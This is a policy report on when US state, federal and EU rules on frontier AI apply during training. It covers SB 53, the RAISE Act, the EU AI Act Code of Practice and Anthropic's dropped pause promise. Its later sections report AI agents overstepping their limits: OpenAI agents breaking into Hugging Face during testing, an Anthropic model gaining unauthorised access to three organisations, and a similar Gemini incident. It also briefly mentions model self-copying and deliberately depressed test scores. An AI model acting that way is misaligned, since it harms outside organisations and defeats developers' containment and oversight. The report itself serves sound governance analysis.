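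This is a lifecycle duty. An established developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic should already have a framework when it starts its next run, but does not have to prepare anything new for that run. A large company training its first frontier model comes under the law when training begins, with no grace period, so it would be safer to publish a framework before then.

The security of unreleased weights is the subject most relevant to a training run in progress. Even on this subject, the company describes its own practices and the law sets no minimum. A developer doesn't have to describe how it filters training data or monitors a model during reinforcement learning, unless it has chosen these as mitigations. It also assesses capabilities against thresholds it sets itself, and can wait until a model exists to do so.

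The duty to comply with the framework could still create a duty that applies before training. If a developer promises in its framework to prepare a forecast, or not to start a run without certain security controls, breaking that promise also breaks California law. However, the developer can weaken a promise without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. A company that is unsure whether it can keep a demanding commitment now has a legal reason to leave it out.

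The revenue test would also allow a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue to train one of the largest models in the world without publishing a framework. The start-up would still have to report serious incidents, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, but this law would set no requirements for its security during training.

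### From internal use to release

SB 53 regulates internal use more than most laws do. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. Staff could have been using a new model for weeks before the first summary arrives, and the office cannot order them to stop.

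By the day it releases a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as release.

Developers have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which can happen at any stage, but the enacted definition is narrow. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose partly trained model was stolen might have nothing to report until someone used the copy to hurt people. Deception by the model counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

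The law is also unclear about incidents early in a training run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations doesn't pass that mark until halfway through, so on a literal reading, an incident in the first half might not involve a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer covers a company that has only begun training a frontier model, which suggests that a model can count as one before it passes the mark. A court could reasonably decide either way.

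By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how well a company can tell before training whether the law will apply to it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, which is limited to $1 million per violation. That is less than 1% of the cost of a $150 million training run, for which SB 1047 could have imposed a $15 million fine. But the Attorney General can sue over a missing framework without proving harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger from the company's activities. Such reports could be the only way for the state to learn about a careless training run.

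California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its conduct during AI development. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

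The break-in occurred while the company was testing its agents, so a rule that begins at release would have helped little. SB 53's incident definitions also fit it poorly. Under that law, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight is a catastrophic risk only if the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Smaller attacks on outsiders are more likely to violate a developer's own framework, if the developer promised to contain its agents during tests.

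### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 does. It would have required a large developer to write and publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and keep records detailed enough to replicate its tests. It would also have prohibited the developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

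These duties applied "before deploying" a model. The bill defined deployment to include a company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. So the company would have needed its protocol before staff used a new model for anything else, but it could have finished training without one.

The passed bill covered only developers that had already trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. A new company therefore would not have needed a protocol before training its first large model, and would have had no duties under the bill during that training run.

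Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

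The amendments replaced most of the act with California's approach (New York State Senate, 2026). They removed the ban on deploying an unreasonably risky model and the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction. They also cut maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and dropped a provision that covered models distilled from frontier models at a computing cost above $5 million.

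The amendments did widen the law in one respect. The passed bill counted harm done by someone else only if, among other things, it was a reasonably foreseeable "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended act drops this test and uses a broader standard, as California's law does.

New York added one duty that California lacks, and it is the closest thing in either state's law to a requirement before training. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services. Because the rule covers development, an established developer needs the statement before it starts a new training run in New York.

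The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contact people, but contains nothing about the planned model. It does not need approval, and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other details change. A company that trained for 100 days without one would owe $100,000 in daily penalties. A newcomer does not meet the definition of a large frontier developer until it begins training, so it arguably does not have to file before then.

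The two laws compare as follows:

| Event | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A company plans a run above 10^26 operations | No duty | No duty specific to the run |
| The run starts | The company becomes a frontier developer; a large one needs a published framework | The same, and a large developer needs a disclosure statement if it develops the model in New York |
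| Staff use the model internally | A large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments every three months, or on a reasonable schedule it chooses | The same, but the state office must agree to any other schedule |
| A critical safety incident occurs | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it occurred |
| The company releases the model | Transparency report | Transparency report |
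| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

New York's rules could become more demanding without another vote, because the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. Requiring notice of planned training runs would seem to qualify, since the notice would give information about safety-relevant activity. Requiring permission for a run would be much harder to justify under the same clause.

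### The federal proposals in 2026

Congress spent much of 2026 considering whether to adopt the state approach, replace it or go further. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, closely tracked the laws in California and New York and a similar bill in Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Like them, it required frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but its penalties ran up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a violation that lasted through a 100-day training run could cost a developer $100 million.

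In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) presented draft AI legislation that would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. In November, three House members announced the outline of another bipartisan proposal (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

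By 4 December there were three major proposals, none of them law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they could affect training.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a dangerous model, but this power would matter mostly after training, because evaluators need a model to test. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. A company would not need approval to start training, though the requirement might discourage it from training a model it expected the regulator to reject.

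The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, reaches furthest into development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, who could learn about a training run while it was under way. An outside regulator might hear of it only at release. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could give a company a reason to contain its agents during training and testing, before it has any customers.

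The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which are different from limits on the size of a training run. A regulator would need a measure of capability, a starting level and a permitted increase over some period. The developer would then have to keep its next model below the level this allows, either by predicting the model's score before training or by testing it during training and stopping when it came close.

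The effect of a limit would depend largely on what it measures. A limit on benchmark scores would catch gains from reinforcement learning that a limit on pretraining loss would miss, but it would also give developers a reason to hold down their models' results in the official tests. Evaluators inside the companies might help by comparing those results with what staff saw in ordinary use.

Developers could also get around a growth limit by improving a model in secret and releasing it in small steps. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover internal models, and enforcing it would require access to them. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even a law enacted in January 2027 would have little effect on training before the middle of 2028.

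Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). That would be very hard to prove for a planned model, because nobody has observed its dangers yet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably making it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

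### Should a government have to approve a training run?

None of these three bills would clearly require a licence to begin training, though the idea of licensing is older than all three. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes licensing as a way to secure compliance before harm occurs, as governments already do in aviation and drug manufacturing. It also notes that licensing could slow innovation and favour established companies.

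One argument for requiring approval before training is that some dangers begin before release. Refusing to let a company sell a model won't help if thieves copied the weights during the training run, or if staff have already given the model broad access to the company's systems.

Another reason to decide early is that less money is at stake before training. A developer loses perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars when a regulator rejects a finished model, but only some preparation when it rejects a plan. A regulator considering a finished model can therefore expect intense pressure to find conditions under which release would be acceptable, and it might seldom dare to use its legal power to block a release.

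Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to build a model of any given ability, and a government would need increasingly intrusive controls to stop them. They also feared that licences would concentrate the market in a few companies, so that a flaw in one company's model could affect many products at once.

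Their first objection is stronger against a permanent ban on a given level of ability than against a licence for the largest training runs at any given time. Only a few companies can afford those runs, and the data centres they require are hard to hide, so a regulator could gain a useful delay at the frontier even if smaller developers eventually caught up. The concern about concentration is harder to answer, because companies that already have large legal and safety teams are best able to satisfy a licensing office.

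The Trump administration rejects mandatory licensing in principle, as the limit in Executive Order 14409 shows. Anthropic's 2024 objection to detailed state standards raises the more practical problem that officials might be wrong about which precautions prevent catastrophes. Before training, they would be judging a project by a compute estimate, a security plan and tests of older models. They could refuse a harmless project or approve a dangerous one, and that approval might make the developer and the public less careful.

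Officials are better placed to judge security. An inspector can check who has access to the weights, whether the developer can stop the run and how it isolates a model that can use tools, without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. A licence that covered only these security conditions would be easier to defend than one that required the developer to prove the future model safe. The regulator could leave dangerous abilities to tests at fixed points during the run.

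## When do EU obligations for general-purpose AI begin?

Under the EU's AI Act, a company building a model for the European market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will take more than 10^25 operations. A company can usually work this out before training starts, and it can begin training without a licence or a reply from the Commission. Most of its other duties apply throughout the life of the model, which in the Commission's view begins with the main pretraining run.

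These duties depend on the model reaching the EU market. Lawyers disagree about how far the duties cover a model that a company uses only internally, and several accidents in the summer of 2026 have made this disagreement important.

### The Act, the Code and the guidelines

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, whom the Act calls providers, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, through its AI Office.

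The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the Code's chapter on severe risks, with comments from companies and civil society. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text and a statement by the experts who chaired the work. Signing and following the Code gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act.

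A company that does not sign the Code must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically breach the Act, but it would lose its easiest way to show compliance.

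The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores them is relying on the court to take its side. They matter here because they cover the weeks before a training run in much more detail than the Act does.

### Which models carry systemic risk?

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however large it is, because it can do only one kind of task.

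The duties that concern catastrophic harm apply only to models with systemic risk, a much smaller class. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before training, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

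The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in California and New York. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter thought it was becoming too low. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it, or at least to give companies a quick and reliable way to contest it.

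The Commission can adjust the threshold. It also accepts in the guidelines that the "most advanced" level will rise over time, so a company can argue that a model above the threshold is no longer near the frontier. This partly addresses the chairs' concern, but the company still has to prove its case.

### Duties before release and duties for the whole lifecycle

Article 55 places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model. It must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

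The article does not give a starting date for any of these obligations. Guidance on timing is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

| Provision | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52(1) | Notifying the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it |
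| Recital 112 | Why early notice is possible | Providers can know before training ends |
| Article 53(1) | Technical documentation | For each model on the market, with updates |
| Article 54 | An EU representative for companies based elsewhere | Before placing the model on the market |
| Article 55(1) | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No stated starting point |
| Recital 114 | Evaluating the model | "In particular" before first placing it on the market |
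| Recital 114 | Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Continuously, along the entire lifecycle |
| Recital 115 | Cybersecurity | Along the entire lifecycle, "if appropriate" |

Recital 113 adds only that the Commission can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it.

Apart from the notification, the Act contains no duty that a company must complete before it starts training. Evaluation is mainly required before release. Risk mitigation and cybersecurity duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, so how early they start depends on when the lifecycle begins, which the Act does not define.

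### Why the lifecycle starts with pretraining

The guidelines set the starting point at the beginning of "the large pre-training run", the main run that gives the model its general abilities. Any smaller experimental runs before it do not count.

The Commission takes a broad view of what a model is because it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Developers distil one model into another, merge the weights of several, compress models and train them further. Anything the same company does to a model after the large pretraining run, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, so the company cannot treat the model as new each time it adds a round of reinforcement learning.

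As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, and the original model carried systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. Few modifications use that much compute today.

On this reading, a developer must have adequate cybersecurity and be assessing risk from the first day of pretraining. A company that planned to secure the weights shortly before launch would be months late. The guidelines allow developers to spread the effort by combining continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

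The Commission's guidelines start a model's lifecycle when pretraining begins, after the developer has chosen the architecture and the data. An official who follows the guidelines can ask what the company did about risk from the first day of the run, but the company decided earlier which virology papers to include. The duty to mitigate risks from "development" might cover that decision, though that definition of the lifecycle makes this harder to argue.

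### How the two-week clock can start before the model exists

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to recital 112, a company can know in advance because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing resources up front.

Because providers plan and allocate compute before the large pretraining run, the Commission concludes that they should estimate the total compute before starting it. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider knows that the model will meet the requirement, and the two-week notification period begins.

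Take a company that plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. The Commission accepts the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is 20% above the threshold, and the company has to notify.

The guidelines also describe a hardware-based method, in which the company multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, called utilisation. One of the Commission's examples uses H100 chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 28 days for this run and would pass 10^25 operations on the 24th day. If the notice period started only then, the notice could arrive ten days after the run ended.

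The company's notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 1.2 × 10^25, and explain how the company arrived at it, including any approximations. It does not need to describe the training data, the safeguards or the abilities the company expects the model to have.

The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of 30% either way, so the true figure for this run could be between about 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^25. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold should track its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed the threshold.

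### What goes into the total

The Commission counts nearly all computing that adds to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The computing used to generate synthetic text that the developer discards also counts, because the developer had to generate all of the text to find the part worth keeping. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining.

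Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can change whether a company must notify. Suppose the same company cuts its training data to 15 trillion tokens, a third of them synthetic. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 operations for training, which is below the threshold. But to produce the synthetic tokens, the company had a model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens and kept the better half. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must notify.

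The total excludes some computing, such as safety tests, failed experiments, the training of a separate reward model and the training of a parent model used in distillation. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, distil it into a small one with a fraction of that computing, and sell only the small one in Europe. The small model might be highly capable and still fall below the threshold, though the Commission could designate it.

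### Arguing that the model is not dangerous

A company can include with its notification an argument that its model, despite its size, does not present systemic risk. The Commission asks the company to provide what it knows about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including benchmark scores forecast by methods such as scaling analyses. It also strongly advises the company to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools.

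As with the exemption in the early drafts of SB 1047, only a company seeking relief has to make a prediction, and companies behind the frontier are the most likely to succeed. But a European provider's duties continue until the Commission accepts its argument, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change or the company misled it.

Planned safeguards don't help the company argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission holds that a model with dangerous abilities still poses this risk even if it has good filters, and that the provider must keep managing it. This seems right, because filters don't protect anyone if someone steals the weights.

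If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company. But it first has to find out about the training run, and a large run outside the EU is not easy to detect.

### From notification to release under the Code

Signatories of the Code have further deadlines, the first of which concerns their safety framework. The framework must define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards for each. It must also specify the points during development when the company will test its models, allocate responsibility among staff, and estimate when the company will have a model that crosses the next tier.

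The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

Suppose the company in the example finishes its estimate on 1 March, starts training the next day and plans to release the model on 1 September. Its latest dates would be:

- 15 March: the notification.
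- 12 April: the framework, if the company notified on the last possible day.
- Five business days after confirming the framework: the AI Office's copy.
- 1 September: a full risk assessment and a report on the model.

Pretraining would end around 30 March, almost two weeks before the framework was due. A newcomer could therefore finish pretraining before deciding how to judge risk and still meet the deadline. The Act would still require it to manage risk continuously in the meantime, but it would be hard to say what standard applied. The gap matters less for OpenAI or Anthropic, because they already have frameworks that cover their next models.

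#### Tests at trigger points

While developing the model, a signatory must run lighter evaluations at trigger points it has set in its framework. It can base these on time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and what tools the model has. For the 28-day run, a developer might test once a week or after each quarter of the planned compute.

These evaluations may be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the company must widen its assessment or carry out a complete one. A complete assessment, which is compulsory at least before release, includes identifying and analysing each risk, deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and adding safeguards if they are not.

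The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points, but the developer must justify the ones it chooses, and the AI Office can read the justification. A company that scheduled its only test for the end of training would have to explain why it didn't test earlier. Even a reasonable schedule can miss abilities that appear only after post-training.

#### Whether to proceed

Measure 4.2 of the Code comes closest to a rule about stopping work on a model. Signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or a signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding.

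Read literally, this commits a developer to pause training if a test at the halfway mark reveals an unacceptable risk, and to resume only after dealing with the problem. Because the commitment also refers to foreseeable risk, the developer would have to act on a trend in the results before the risk became unacceptable.

Two things weaken this measure. First, the steps it lists are withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. It does not list halting a training run, though its general wording covers that. Second, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must include a safety margin and justify the criteria to the AI Office, but the Code does not set the level.

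It is also unclear whether the rule applies before the large pretraining run begins. The more natural reading is that it applies once the company has test results, or at least good reason to expect bad ones, because the Code requires the full assessment only before release and a company with no model has little to assess. A developer whose last model ended just below a risk tier would have such a reason before it started the next. A strict reader could still argue that starting the run counts as proceeding, so the company must first judge the risks acceptable.

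#### The report at release

A signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. In the report, the company describes how it developed the model, the results of its evaluations, and its safeguards, and justifies in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead with development as well as release, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

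The AI Office has no set period to review this material before the public can use the model. The company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must normally update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

#### Incidents during training

European rules on incidents are broader than California's, under which a theft of the weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Commission counts any serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including theft of the weights or the model copying itself to outside systems. The Code gives signatories five days to report an incident after they learn of the model's involvement, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The duty covers the model's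 entire lifecycle, so signatories would have to report the theft of a half-trained model.

### Who signed, and what did developers object to?

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's FAQ on *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among those that signed in the summer of 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

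Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint is partly justified, because Article 55 does not mention a four-week deadline for a framework, trigger points or a decision on whether to continue development. The Commission answers that the Code is only one way to comply. That is true, but a company that chooses another way faces the gap analysis and the additional questions.

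Google signed but worried that the rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. The Commission points to Article 78 of the Act, which requires it to protect confidential business information. In its guidelines, it also promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages companies to talk to the AI Office informally during training. Since the EU does not have to approve a model before release, a delay would come mainly from the company's own work.

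A broader objection was that the rules came too soon. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission declined, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect the following month, with some allowances. The Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, and they do not have to retrain those models if that is impossible. A company releasing its first model with systemic risk can also expect particular consideration.

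The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delays key obligations and eases the rules for some businesses, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The main delay, to December 2027 or August 2028, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI in regulated products, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still went ahead on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

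### What if the model never reaches the EU market?

The Act applies to a provider only if the provider places its model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Placing a model on the market includes selling access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), offering downloads or putting the model into a chatbot. Training a model in the United States for American customers does not count.

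Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. This is hard to reconcile with a model lifecycle that begins at pretraining. One summary by Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, lists pretraining and post-training among the activities outside the Act's scope. Another summary, on the group's page *All Governances Papers*, mentions only experimentation and planning. It concludes more cautiously that such activities do not trigger the Act "per se".

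The two provisions can be reconciled. A company that trains a model and never releases it has no duties as a provider. If it does release the model, or trains it with that aim, it is responsible for the model's lifecycle, including the training run. The guidelines take this approach when they address companies planning to train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market.

But that makes an early duty depend on the company's intentions. A developer that has not decided where to sell its model could believe in good faith in March that it has no need to notify the Commission, then decide in September to launch in Europe. It would have to notify the Commission then, and the AI Office could ask how the developer had managed risk during the training run but could no longer influence the run.

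The obligations are harder to apply to internal use. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, they should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing the model on the market if the process is essential for providing a product to others.

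Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write the software behind its European chatbot. A lawyer for the AI Office could call that use essential. The company's lawyer would reply that engineers could have written the code themselves. The company's lawyer would also argue that the Act refers only to "placing on the market" for general-purpose models and uses "putting into service" for AI systems. Apollo Research acknowledges that this second argument can be made. Eliška Andrš takes a wider view of the Act's scope in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) and warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

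The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 raised the same question. Andrš notes that, by OpenAI's account, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. If that model was an earlier stage of one that OpenAI later sold in Europe, the Commission's broad idea of a model would cover it. If it was a separate model that never left the company, the case for applying the Act is much weaker, although the danger to Hugging Face was the same.

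### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and test it, require a company to reduce risks, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

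These powers mostly concern the finished product. The Commission has no express power to stop a training run. It could require a company to reduce a risk during development, and the threat of losing the European market might persuade the company to pause. But a developer willing to give up European sales could continue training.

The AI Office says in its FAQ that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. These dialogues began in 2025, so the office had already received information about companies' practices before it could penalize any of them.

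Within weeks, on 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions under Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The office also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints.

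On 11 September, after further questions about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents.

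In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) notes that Google has reported a similar incident with a Gemini model.

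Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these cases. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report it, but warn that the Act may not require a report on the next incident.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone, and for pay high enough to compete for technical experts. They also wanted a team dedicated to tracking where frontier development was heading, because the existing staff had too many urgent deadlines to do it. An office with so few staff can log a notice that a company will use 1.2 × 10^25 operations on a training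 run, but it would struggle to ask the company good questions about the run before it ends four weeks later.

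## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause training?

No law in force in the United States or the EU clearly requires a developer to halt a training run that is becoming dangerous. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model was about to become more dangerous than the company's security could handle. It added an exception for competition in October 2024 and dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. It still promises to delay development in two situations, but neither is likely to arise when competition is close.

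### The promise in version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of the policy loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) covered models with a certain potential to cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chess program was ASL-1 because it plainly posed no such risk. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. Claude 2 showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much.

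A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not lower its level, because someone who stole the model could undo that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost. The level also depended on the model's most dangerous stage, so a base model could be ASL-3 before any post-training.

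Anthropic promised "deployment measures" to control how people used a model and "containment measures" to deal with the danger of merely possessing it. The containment measures had to be ready before it trained a model at that level. For ASL-3, the company would:

- make it unlikely that criminals, terrorists or other non-state attackers could steal the weights, and expensive for governments to do so;
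- share its training methods only with staff who needed to know them;
- define ASL-4 and design tests for its warning signs.

Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not do these things in time. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to its existing models. The financial promise mattered because a company that needs revenue from its next model to pay for its chips can't easily stop training.

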